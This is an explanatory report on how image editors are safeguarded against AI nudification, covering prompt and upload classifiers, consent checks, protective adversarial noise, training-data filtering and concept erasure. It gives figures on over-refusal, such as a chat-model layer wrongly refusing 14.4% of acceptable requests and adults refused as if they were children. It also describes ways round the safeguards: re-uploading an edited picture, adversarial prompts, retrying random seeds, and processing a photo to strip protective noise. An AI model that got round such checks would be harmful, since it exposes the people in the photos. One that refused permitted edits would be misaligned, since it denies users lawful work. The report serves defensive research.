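Letting the chat model refuse requests also makes the system wrongly refuse more of them. In its March 2025 tests of image generation in GPT-4o, OpenAI used prompts from outside testers asked to attack the system. With only the filters on prompts and finished images, 4.5% of results were unsafe and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could refuse as well, unsafe results fell to 2.9% but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. On prompts that reflected real-world use, both rates changed by only 0.3 percentage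 points, so most of the extra refusals probably fell on borderline requests. The chat model adds more than a memory of the conversation, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many wrongful refusals the memory causes.

A user can also defeat the check by saving a half-finished picture and uploading it in a new conversation, where the service treats it as the original. To link it to the first photo, the operator would have to keep users' photos, or at least fingerprints of them, after each conversation ends.

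On balance, an operator should judge the whole conversation, and the first photo is the most valuable part. Comparing each new request with that photo doesn't require guessing anyone's motives. Operators should be more cautious about what users say about themselves, and should give more weight to statements that make a request look worse than to those that make it look better. An abuser gains a lot by pretending to own a swimwear shop, but nobody gains by falsely admitting that a colleague hasn't agreed.

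### Real people and children

For GPT-4o's image tools, OpenAI built a classifier that sorts every uploaded photo into one of three groups: no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child. If a photo shows an adult and a child, the classifier is supposed to label it "child". In OpenAI's test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier detected 99% of the realistic people.

It was less accurate on age. It recognised 97% of the 1,113 children, missing about 33, but a fifth of the images it labelled "child" did not show a child. It correctly labelled only 77.6% of the adults. OpenAI had tuned it to answer "child" when in doubt.

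At launch, OpenAI didn't allow any edits to photos of realistic children, so an adult with a young face could be refused when they try to recolour their own coat. An operator could limit such refusals by applying the age label only to edits that affect clothing or the body. An adult mistaken for a child would then lose only those edits, which seems acceptable for the sake of protecting children. Finding children in photos is hard in other settings too. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), the best method for finding them in collections of captioned images caught 94%.

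A label marking a photo as showing a real adult is weak evidence of abuse, because most lawful portrait edits also start from such a photo. An operator can use the label to apply stricter rules about clothing or refuse these photos altogether. OpenAI's *Sora 2 system card* describes something close to the second approach for a video generator. At first, the company restricted uploads of all videos and of images that showed a realistic person. A complete ban on such images would prevent nudification from an uploaded photo, but it would also block lawful edits such as restoring old family portraits.

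### Known and new abuse images

Services can also compare an upload's fingerprint with those of abuse images that investigators have identified. Hive's commercial tool returns any matches with a number for how much each differs from the upload, according to its documentation, *CSAM Detection*. OpenAI uses a similar tool from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit. When OpenAI confirms a match, it rejects the upload, bans the user and reports the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. NCMEC also offers a list for AI-generated material, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*.

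Matching uploads against lists of known abuse images is probably the most reliable input check, and it catches people who upload existing abuse images to alter them. It doesn't flag an ordinary school photo, which won't be on any list.

Services use classifiers to find abuse images that nobody has listed. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five on the market. In November 2026 OpenAI released another, free to organisations that it has vetted. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the new classifier flags 48% fewer uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. At fal, one of the early partners, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. The other 28% went unconfirmed, which is a good reason to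 have a person check the image before anyone reports a user to the police.

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. They praise OpenAI for publishing these figures, since other developers of such classifiers don't, which leaves no way to tell whether their products are any better.

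Like fingerprint matching, a CSAM classifier run on uploads won't catch an ordinary photo that someone plans to nudify. Even a perfect classifier would pass a photo of a clothed child at a birthday party, because it isn't abuse material. For nudification, the classifier is more useful when run on the edited image.

### What developers publish

OpenAI has published the clearest measurement of what an input check adds. It reports that in its Images 2.0 test, the prompt check by itself caught 77.2% of the images that broke the rules in the ordinary mode and 47.8% in the slower thinking mode. Presumably the requests that still produced violating images in the thinking mode were less blatant. The image check would have caught most of these images too. The prompt check was the only one to catch 60 of 685 violating images in the ordinary mode and 49 of 464 in the thinking mode, or roughly a tenth.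 Blocking a request at this point also prevents a nude picture from being made at all, even on the operator's own computers, a benefit these figures don't measure.

OpenAI breaks down its results for Images 2.5 by subject. When testers used prompts meant to produce forbidden sexual images, 0.52% led to an unsafe picture that a user would have seen, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. OpenAI says the difference isn't statistically significant. The percentages fit a test of 193 prompts, in which case the number of unsafe pictures fell from four to one. OpenAI doesn't separate blocks on the request from blocks on the finished picture.

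Google describes its safeguards in more general terms. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* mentions "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities" (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). For Nano Banana Pro, another of its image models, the company says it filters training data and tests for child safety. Outside tests give more information about how often Google's image editors refuse requests.

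| Tester | System | Test | Abusive requests that got through | Lawful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o image generation (2025) | Sexual content, prompts from human testers | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| OpenAI | Images 2.5 | Sexual content | 0.52% | None given |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Eleven kinds of risk | 12.9% | 14.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT Image 1 Mini | Eleven kinds of risk | 18.4% | 11.5% |
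| Yang and colleagues | Qwen, hosted | Eleven kinds of risk | 92.8% | 4.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5 | Harm split between photo and instruction | 29.0% | None given |
| Lee and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | Harm split between photo and instruction | 51.6% | None given |

These rows aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI and Lee and colleagues counted harmful pictures, while Yang and colleagues counted allowed requests. All the figures describe complete systems, so some of the protection comes from checks on the finished image. But the difference between under 1% and 29% for one company's products is large, and much of it probably comes from the prompts. A company's average on its own test is weak evidence of how its system handles requests in which neither the photo nor the sentence looks bad.

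OpenAI published false positive rates in 2025 but left them out for Images 2.0 and 2.5. This is a step backwards, because outsiders can't tell whether the newer systems got better at recognising abuse or just refuse more requests.

### Asking for consent

Instead of guessing at consent from other evidence, an operator can ask about it directly.

The simplest check is a box that the user ticks to say the person in the photo agreed. The service then allows the edit whether or not the statement is true, so the tick is almost worthless as evidence of consent. On a service run honestly, the box still makes the rule clear and gives the operator a simple reason to close the account of a user who lies.

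Requiring proof that the user is the person in the photo would be a far stronger check. The user records a short live video, software compares the face in it with the one in the photo, and the service allows the edit if they match. This would stop most people from making nude images of a classmate or colleague, because their faces wouldn't match. It would still fail to protect some people whose siblings look like them, or a victim whose partner forces her to record the video. In a group photo, the software would have to match a live video to every person whose body the edit changes. Even with a match, the edit would be unacceptable if the person is a minor. Photographers and retouchers couldn't use this check for most of their work, which is editing pictures of other people.

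Users who want to edit photos of someone else would need that person's documented consent. A swimwear shop, for example, could submit its model's signed release, and the operator could then allow the kinds of edit it covers. But the user supplies the release and could forge it. It would be better for the operator to contact the model directly, tell her what the shop wants to do and let her withdraw permission later. That is too slow for a free app, though an agency that edits photos of the same few models every week could probably accept the delay.

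An opt-out relies on the person who uploads a photo to protect it. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* describes a setting that X added to its upload menu to stop Grok from editing a user's photos. It only blocks requests that tag Grok in a reply to the post, so people can still edit the photo in other ways. Only the uploader can use the setting, so a woman in the background of a friend's holiday picture can't use it to protect her own image.

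OpenAI has offered public figures a different kind of opt-out, which covers pictures of them regardless of who asks. Extending it to everyone would mean recognising private people's faces, so anyone who wanted protection would first have to give the company a scan of their face. Tools should refuse edits that expose someone's body unless the person shown has opted in, because most people will never hear about a setting they need to change, and people who appear in someone else's photos can't change it.

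### Making abuse costly for the account holder

Every check lets some abuse through, so operators also try to discourage repeated attempts. A limit on the number of edits is the mildest measure and needs no personal information. It would slow the heaviest users, but one picture is enough to humiliate someone, and most users behind the confirmed Grok cases appeared only once.

Limiting refused requests makes more sense than limiting all requests. A shop might edit 500 photos in a day, but it has little reason to try 20 versions of a request that the service keeps refusing. OpenAI has introduced a similar penalty for people who try to find child abuse material through ChatGPT. It shows them a warning and a way to get help, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, Newsroom America reports. After repeated violations, OpenAI can close the account or report the person to the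 authorities. Starting with a pause is sensible because classifiers make mistakes, and someone wrongly flagged loses access for a day rather than permanently.

Such penalties work only if the operator can tell users apart. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* makes app developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law and recommends coded identifiers, which would link a user's repeated attempts without revealing their name. There is a good case for making these identifiers compulsory for photo edits, because they are useful and reduce privacy only slightly.

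Requiring payment is a stronger safeguard, because a card usually links an account to a name and makes it more expensive to open a new account after a ban. But customers of nudification websites already pay, and X's paywall did not stop subscribers from nudifying photos.

Requiring an identity document would probably deter the most people, because a victim or the police could find out who made the picture. It would also intrude on privacy far more than the other checks. Millions of people who only want to recolour a coat would have to hand over a passport, and the operator would hold their identities next to their private photos, so a single breach could expose both. People without documents would lose access, and so might people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone trying out a different gender presentation on their own portrait.

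The most determined abusers could move to a nudification website that doesn't ask for identity documents. We can only guess how many would, but the possibility weakens the case for demanding documents from everyone. An operator that wants identity checks should require them only for edits that expose more of a real person's body, and should delete the document once it has confirmed who the user is.

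## Protective noise added to photos before they are posted

Protective noise is a very slight change that the person in a photo makes to it before posting. It is meant to make later AI edits fail while leaving the photo looking almost the same to people. Unlike checks on requests and uploads, it needs no cooperation from whoever runs the editor, but the best test of it against nudification so far had discouraging results.

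### How the noise works

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced a method called PhotoGuard. It treats a photo $x$ as a long list of colour values between 0 and 1 and adds a change $\delta$ to them, within a strict limit:

$$x_{\text{protected}} = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \frac{16}{255}$$

The left side of the limit is the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, so no value can change by more than 16 steps, or about 6% of the range.

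Random noise of that size barely affects the edit, so the software has to calculate the noise for a particular photo and editing model. It works out how a tiny change to each pixel value would affect the model, shifts all the values in the most disruptive direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. PhotoGuard does this 200 times.

The simpler version of PhotoGuard disrupts the encoder $\mathcal{E}$, which compresses the photo before the drawing starts. It looks for noise that makes the compressed photo resemble a compressed grey square, $z_{\text{grey}}$:

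$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/255} \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{grey}}\|_2^2$$

Later methods disrupt other parts of the process. *DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) disrupts the first drawing step, when an inpainting model already reproduces fine details such as a face. *AdvPaint* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) disrupts attention, the calculations that relate parts of the picture to each other and to the words of the request. *DiffVax* (Ozden, Kara and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to produce noise that makes the regenerated area come out blank. The network takes 0.07 seconds per photo, compared with 131 seconds for DiffusionGuard and up to 912 for PhotoGuard.

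### Protection against a different edit

Most of this work assumed an abuser who keeps the person and replaces the surroundings, for example to fake a celebrity's arrest. Choi and colleagues' test set had 42 images: 32 celebrity portraits, five animals and five objects. Ozden and colleagues also assumed the person would stay the same. Jeon and colleagues tested replacing the main subject, but they were worried about fake news and the misuse of art.

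Nudification replaces the body and keeps the face and surroundings. Jeon and colleagues point out that the mask over the body also removes any noise under it, so noise on the clothes is lost. Only the noise on the face and background remains, and it has to ruin a body that the model draws elsewhere in the picture.

### What BODYBENCH found

Qiwei and colleagues built BODYBENCH to test whether protective noise can prevent nudification. They generated 648 synthetic photos of clothed adults, none of them real people, with three photos for each combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four everyday settings. Each photo has 11 masks, which cover the body, the face, the surroundings, combinations of these, and the body with a wider margin. The researchers applied the four methods of adding noise, then prompted an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make each person nude.

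They measured three things about the results. Sexualisation, $S$, adds the output of a nudity detector (1 if it finds any exposed body part on its list, otherwise 0) to a skin-exposure ratio (from 0 to 1, higher when the software finds more bare skin), so it runs from 0 to 2. Naturalness comes from a model trained on about 500,000 human choices between pictures. Recognisability is a face-recognition program's comparison of the edited face with the original. The headline figure uses only the first:

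$$\text{DefenseScore} = 1 - \frac{S}{2}$$

With no protection and a mask that fits the body exactly, $S$ averaged 1.023, for a score of $1 - 1.023/2$, or about 0.489. Unprotected photos score this high because the model often fails to draw a nude body inside such a tight outline. AdvPaint had the best result, with an average $S$ of 0.098 and a score of $1 - 0.098/2 = 0.951$. Since the detector adds either 0 or 1 to $S$, it found nudity in at most about one in ten of those pictures.

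To get 0.951, the researchers gave AdvPaint the exact mask that the abuser would use, which nobody posting a photo could know. Editing software commonly widens a mask by a few pixels and softens its edge so that the new area blends in, and the nudification tools that Qiwei and colleagues surveyed outline the body in many different ways. The table shows the DefenseScore for photos 512 pixels wide when the defender plans for an exact body mask and the abuser uses a different one.

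| Noise | Exact mask | 7 pixels wider | 15 pixels wider | 31 pixels wider | Body and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

AdvPaint's score falls to 0.283 with the widest body mask. An unprotected photo scores 0.110 with the same mask, so the noise still has some effect. But it is hardly enough to protect someone who posts a photo, because $S$ still averages 1.434. Bare skin can contribute at most 1 to $S$, so the detector must have found nudity in at least 43% of the pictures.

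PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard did worse than no noise at all when the mask was exact. DiffVax reached 0.64, but its noise was easy to see, partly because it has no fixed limit on its changes and partly because its developers hadn't trained it for this kind of edit. Ozden and colleagues report that DiffVax copes well with unfamiliar masks, which is hard to reconcile with its fall from 0.64 to 0.16 when the mask was widened by 7 pixels. Both findings could be right for the edits each group tested. DiffVax might do better if it were retrained on edits to the body.

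### Why earlier tests looked better

Earlier researchers mostly edited a protected photo and an unprotected copy in the same way, then measured how much the two results differed. Two common measures, PSNR and SSIM, compare pixels and local structure. If the results differed a lot, they concluded that the noise had worked.

Suppose the unprotected photo produces a nude figure in front of a clean kitchen wall, and the protected one produces a nude figure in another pose in front of a blotchy wall. A pixel comparison would rate the noise as effective because the images differ a lot, even though the person is nude in both. In BODYBENCH, PSNR and SSIM had almost no relationship with the DefenseScore (correlations of −0.16 and −0.18). A measure of how well the whole picture matches the written request had a somewhat stronger correlation, at −0.55, but it is also affected by pose, background and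 photographic style.

BODYBENCH's score may overstate how well the noise works. The researchers saw their software misclassify noisy skin as clothing or fail to detect it, so some protected pictures probably show more nudity than $S$ indicates.

### Whether people would still recognise the face

Three of the methods did sharply reduce recognisability, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means an identical face. Unprotected edits with the exact mask averaged 0.602, compared with 0.104 for PhotoGuard, 0.093 for DiffusionGuard and 0.090 for AdvPaint. These lower scores do not necessarily mean that the noise hides who the person is.

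These numbers come from a face-recognition program and don't show whether people would still recognise the face. Qiwei and colleagues report no test with human viewers. The noise is meant to disrupt neural networks, including face-recognition programs, so the program's score could drop sharply while a classmate still sees the same face. Classmates can also recognise a person's hair, tattoo or kitchen. The abuser still has the original photo and can put the original face back, which is why Qiwei and colleagues don't count a damaged face as meaningful protection if the body is still nude.

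### Newer editors and newer noise

BODYBENCH used a single editing model, which PhotoGuard's developers were already using in early 2023. All four methods target that model, which gave them an advantage in the test. Qiwei and colleagues expect the noise to work even less well on the newer models behind many nudification services, because noise calculated for one model often fails on another.

Many newer editors, however, need no mask. They take in the whole protected photo, including the noise on the clothes, so the main weakness that BODYBENCH exposed doesn't arise. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) presents noise designed for two such open-weight editors, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit. These editors repeatedly look up details in the source photo as they generate the new image. VETO's noise scatters those lookups across the photo, so the editor can't pick out the details it needs. The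 person posting the photo doesn't have to guess what instruction someone will give the editor.

VETO's noise cut FLUX.2's success rate on 300 editing tasks from 81% to 3.3%. Even PhotoGuard's encoder method cut it to 12% when its noise was recalculated for FLUX.2, though that noise was more visible. VETO's noise also worked on four variants of FLUX.2 without being recalculated, which matters because abusers often run modified copies of a model.

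These results are much better than BODYBENCH's, but they don't show that VETO prevents nudification. The tasks covered ordinary edits, defamation and graphic violence. The grader also marked an edit as a failure if the person's identity was lost, so a nude body with an unrecognizable face could have counted as successful protection.

Posting a photo can also damage the noise and remove much of its protection, even if the person applied it correctly. Grebe and colleagues made a sturdier version of VETO and tested how often edits still worked. Edits succeeded at 3% of their normal rate when the photo was left unaltered after the noise was added, and at 55% after compression and resizing meant to imitate a social network's processing.

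Other recent methods address particular gaps. *Anti-Inpainting* (2025) calculates its noise against many different masks. This is the right approach to the problem BODYBENCH found, but BODYBENCH didn't test it. *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) targets editing instructions that aren't known when the photo is posted, and reports better protection on two editors than the methods it was compared with. *DiE-VL* (2026) disrupts how a vision-language model interprets the photo and the instruction, and doesn't need access to the editor's weights. *Copying As Defense* (2026) reports that one existing approach, which suppresses the editor's use of the source photo, is less reliable when the person fills less of the frame. This is a concern for full-body photos, which are an obvious choice for nudification.

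Hosted editors pose a different problem, because outsiders can't inspect the model. Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *MIRAGE* that older kinds of noise were ineffective against OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's editors. Their own noise makes an innocent photo look sexually explicit to the editor's safety filter, which then refuses any edit. Each service refused to edit more than 88% of the protected photos, and most refusals survived compression and cropping. An abuser who processed the photo with other AI models could cut the refusal rate to 12.5% on Google's and xAI's editors, though this also damaged the picture.

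Nasery and colleagues didn't test nudification either. They used requests such as moving a person into an office. Their noise gives little protection against a model on someone's own computer, which has no filter to trigger. It also helps least on services that already refuse to undress people. A photo that looks explicit to an editor's filter may also look explicit to a social network's filter, which could lead to a false report of CSAM if the photo shows a child.

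### Who has to do the work

Salman and colleagues argued from the start that the companies developing the models should be responsible for protecting photos. They proposed that developers offer a protection service and train each new model so that existing protection would still work against it. Responsible companies could do this, but they can also refuse nudification requests. The businesses and individuals who cause most concern could keep using models without that training.

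Social networks are in a better position to add the noise, since they could use a method as fast as DiffVax to treat every photo after compressing it. They would still have to choose which editors to defend against, and the noise would also spoil harmless edits, such as changing a friend's coat from red to green.

Without such help, each potential victim has to find the software, treat every photo before posting it and hope that the noise works against whichever editor an abuser chooses. She also has to persuade friends, her school and her employer to treat the pictures they post of her. An abuser can save one of her protected photos, which she can't then update, and wait for an editor that the noise doesn't affect. She can replace her own old photos with protected versions, but not the unprotected copies that other people have already saved.

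## Training the model not to produce nudity

People who post photos can't choose which editor others will use on their photos, but the developer of an image model can affect every editor built on it by making the model bad at drawing nude bodies. The developer can leave sexual images out of the training data, train the model to return a clothed result, or use concept erasure, which changes a finished model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content.

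### Leaving sexual images out of the training data

A model trained on few images of nude bodies should draw them badly, but training sets can be too large for people to check for nudity by hand. Developers trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, a public list of about five billion links to captioned pictures.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that LAION-5B linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The dataset's maintainers have used fingerprints of known CSAM and keyword matching to remove such material, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. But a model trained without CSAM can still produce it by combining what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography. Thorn and other child-safety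 groups therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 gives a rough idea of what filtering nudity out of the training data achieves. Its developers removed the images that an automatic score rated most likely to be sexual. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested it on I2P, a standard set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 417 of the results, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Filtering may not explain the whole drop, because the two versions also differ in other ways. Retraining took 150,000 hours of GPU time, and some users complained that the pictures had got worse.

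*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses* made a cleaner comparison by training matching models from scratch, with and without filtering. It filtered out images of children instead of nudity. Because testing for CSAM would have been illegal and unethical, the paper tested whether the models could still generate a child wearing glasses. The filter removed about 27% of all the images in each of two collections, but by the paper's estimate it left at least 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller one and about 519,000 in the larger.

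That was enough for the models to learn from. With the filtered models, a user needed at most 12 prompts for a 95% chance of getting an image of a child wearing glasses, so more than one prompt in five worked. The children looked seven to eight years older than those from the unfiltered models, though. To simulate a perfect filter, the researchers asked an existing model for a cartoon character created after its training, and no prompt produced it. Complete filtering can therefore work against prompts, but even the most sensitive automatic filter they tested missed some children and wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

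Filters for nudity might do better, since a bare body is arguably easier to recognise than someone's age. But it's hard to know how well commercial filters work, because developers publish little about them. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers FLUX 3, which the company trained on more than a billion images. For illegal content, the company lists "preprocessing, deduplication and filtering" but gives no figures, and the EU's form doesn't require any. Ana-Maria Crețu, first author on the filtering study, has criticised companies for publicly supporting child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well these work, according to CISPA, the German research centre where she works.

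### Training the model to keep people dressed

An image model on its own always returns a picture, so it can't refuse in words as a chat model can. Training it to refuse means training it to return something harmless, such as the same photo unchanged.

Developers can use pairs of pictures to train a model not to produce nudity. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that uses pairs showing the same scene with and without nudity, and trains the model to prefer the version without it. Since the rest of the scene stays the same, the training signal comes mostly from the nudity.

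*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) trained an inpainting model in two stages. The first stage used unsafe prompts and masked pictures, each paired with a safe picture as the correct answer. The second used examples labelled safe or unsafe, and compared the model's reconstruction of the masked area with that of a frozen copy. Training rewarded the model for reconstructing the area better than the copy on safe examples and penalised it for doing so on unsafe ones.

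The complete GuardPaint system leaves the main image generator unchanged, so it wouldn't protect a copy of the generator that someone downloads and runs alone. A separate model checks the unfinished picture, and if it detects something unsafe, the inpainting model proposes repairs. In testing, the checker recognised 78% of nude pictures. If none of the repairs is good enough, the system continues with the original picture. To prevent nudification, an editor should instead return nothing when it can't make a picture safe.

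Black Forest Labs has published more relevant results, because its tests included requests to undress a clothed person in an uploaded photo. The company hired a firm called Cinder to test its FLUX.2 models and several competing models with nearly 4,000 prompts. Human labellers judged whether the person in the result was undressed and still identifiable. They also noted how a model avoided the request, for example by ignoring it or cropping the picture.

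Extra training reduced successful attacks by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. Less than a tenth as many attacks succeeded on the released models as on other popular open-weight models. These encouraging results suggest that many developers could do much more than they do now. But the company published success rates only relative to the worst model tested, so we can't tell how many attacks still succeed. If 500 attacks had worked on an early version, a 98% reduction would leave 10 and a 77% reduction would leave 115. The results also combine undressing with other attacks, including ones that used no photo, and they don't cover what happens after someone modifies the model.

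### Erasing nudity from a finished model

Gandikota and colleagues wanted a way to remove a concept without retraining the whole model. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), aims to make a picture $x$ less likely the more strongly it shows the unwanted concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the original weights and $\theta$ are the edited ones. The denominator is the probability that the picture shows the concept, and $\eta$ sets how heavily that probability counts against the picture.

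A diffusion model predicts noise instead of calculating these probabilities directly. Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the division into a subtraction, which gives a target that the model can learn:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\,d, \qquad \text{where } d = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)$$

The left side is the edited model's noise prediction for a half-finished picture $z_t$ at step $t$, when the prompt is "nudity". The first term on the right is the original model's unconditional prediction, made without a prompt. The concept's direction, $d$, is the change that the word "nudity" makes to the original model's prediction. Ordinary generation adds a multiple of $d$ to move the picture towards the prompt, but ESD subtracts it, so the same prompt now moves the picture away from nudity.

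Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for one number in the grid without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity". With $\eta = 1$, the target is $0.2 - (0.5 - 0.2) = -0.1$, and with $\eta = 3$, it is $-0.7$.

The training needs no nude photos. The model being edited produces half-finished pictures for the word "nudity", and a frozen copy of the original makes two predictions for each picture, one with the word and one without it. The software adjusts the edited model towards a target calculated from those predictions, and repeats the process 1,000 times. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues changed only layers that don't read the prompt directly, so that the erasure would work even when the prompt doesn't mention nudity.

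On the I2P prompts, ESD reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, far fewer than the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced. More erasure meant more damage to other pictures:

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity erased | Loss of accuracy when a classifier identifies ordinary objects in the model's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

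Later training can bring erased content back, a problem that *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) calls a lack of "erasure persistence". Gandikota and colleagues were therefore too optimistic when they wrote that users couldn't get around the erasure even with access to the weights. *All but One* (2023) also criticises ESD for tending to replace the erased concept with something unrelated.

### Erasure in newer models

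Many erasure methods target the separate layers through which Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes in the prompt. Newer models such as FLUX process the words and the picture together in transformers, and learn to predict a direction of change instead of noise. ESD's subtraction still makes sense for such a direction, but the older methods vary in how well they work on these models. *SHIFT* (2026) compares several of them on FLUX.1 [dev], using the I2P prompts and counting each exposed body part.

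| Method | All detections | Parts common to both sexes | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 406 | 161 | 38 |
| ESD | 506 | 329 | 145 | 32 |
| EAP | 386 | 287 | 86 | 13 |
| CA | 344 | 253 | 65 | 26 |
| MACE | 256 | 173 | 55 | 28 |
| UCE | 173 | 122 | 39 | 12 |

ESD removed only 16% of the detections. UCE, which calculates new attention weights directly instead of training them, removed 71%.

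Two thirds of the original model's detections are in the "common" column. *EraseAnything++* (2026) gives separate counts for the same model, and the ones that add up to that column's total of 406 appear to be for armpits, bellies, buttocks and feet. Much of what these tests count as nudity could therefore appear in ordinary holiday photos. Counts from different papers are also hard to compare. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports 646 detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports 209 for the same model and prompts, using a stricter detector setting and a shorter list of body parts.

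Researchers have since developed methods for the newer models. *EraseAnything++* extends erasure to video and tries to balance it against picture quality. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as a reward to maximise, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) covers the removal of several concepts at once. *Obliviate* (2026) applies erasure to models that predict a picture piece by piece. *SafeDiffusion-R1*, which also uses rewards, cut nudity detections from 646 to 15 on an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Researchers can now remove nearly all the nudity from that model's output, at least on standard prompts.

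### How often the nudity comes back

Standard prompts are an easy test, because people who want nude pictures will try other wording. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary sexual prompts, prompts written to get past safeguards, and edits of pictures that already showed nudity. It used FLUX.1 [dev] for generation and the related FLUX.1 Kontext for editing. The table shows how many results still contained nudity.

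| Method | 854 sexual prompts | 1,039 adversarial prompts | Edits of 449 nude pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 207 | 449 | 402 |
| ESD | 48 | 193 | 397 |
| EraseAnything | 86 | 265 | 400 |
| SLD | 46 | 220 | 319 |
| UVR | 40 | 97 | 151 |

With ESD, the model produced nudity for 5.6% of the ordinary prompts and 18.6% of the adversarial ones. ESD did much better here than in SHIFT's test of the same model, perhaps because the two groups set ESD up differently. SLD and the researchers' own method, UVR, steer the picture during generation without changing the weights, so a user who runs the model at home can leave out either method.

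A model's output also depends on chance. The model starts each picture from random noise, so the same prompt can produce a clothed person one time and a nude one the next. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) describes a test that takes prompts that looked safe with one random start and tries each with 20 others. Abusers can also retry a prompt. If it produces nudity only 2% of the time, 20 attempts still give a 33% chance of at least one nude picture.

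Erasure may also just teach a model to avoid a concept it could still draw. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) tests this by giving erased models a visual hint, such as part of a picture to complete by inpainting or a half-finished one to continue. These hints are worryingly similar to what an image editor receives every time someone uses it. The researchers also found that more thorough erasure did more damage to unrelated concepts.

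### Why editing is harder

An uploaded photo supplies the face and usually the pose, skin tone and rough body shape. The model only has to fill in general anatomy, so it can do serious harm even if the person was never in its training data. Removing particular people from that data would therefore make no difference.

The source photo also influences an edit more than the prompt does. Yang, Li and colleagues measured how strongly the parts of the model that build the picture draw on each. When FLUX generates a picture from text, the prompt sets the overall picture within about three steps. When Kontext edits a photo, the source photo remains the main influence for most of the process. Erasure methods mostly change how a model responds to words, which helps explain why ESD and EraseAnything made almost no difference to the 449 nude pictures. ESD did better on a separate set of 207, where 94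 of its results contained nudity, compared with 175 from the unmodified editor.

These figures are bad news for anyone whose real nude photo has been stolen, but they probably understate how well erasure works against nudification. The people in the test photos were already nude, so the model only had to copy what was there. When the photo shows a clothed person, the nudity has to come from the model's weights, where erasure has an effect. NVIDIA's *black forest labs flux 1 kontext dev*, a description of the editor, reports that the editor's developers trained it specifically not to turn uploaded photos into synthetic NCII and had outside testers attack 21 versions of the Kontext models. That training could work well on clothed photos even though 402 of the 449 nude photos stayed nude.

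The most useful test would apply each erasure method to an image editor, run the editor on photos of clothed people, and measure how often it undresses them. Cinder's tests for Black Forest Labs come closest, but they cover the company's own training methods and don't give a separate figure for undressing.

### What else the model stops drawing

A low nudity count can mean that a model has lost the ability to draw ordinary bodies. *SAEmnesia* (2025) lists 28 nudity detections for an erasure method called AdvUnlearn, none of them bare bellies. CA, a much weaker method, left 838, including 180 bellies. AdvUnlearn's pictures also matched their prompts less well. A model that never shows a belly is unlikely to be much use for images of swimwear, sport or physiotherapy.

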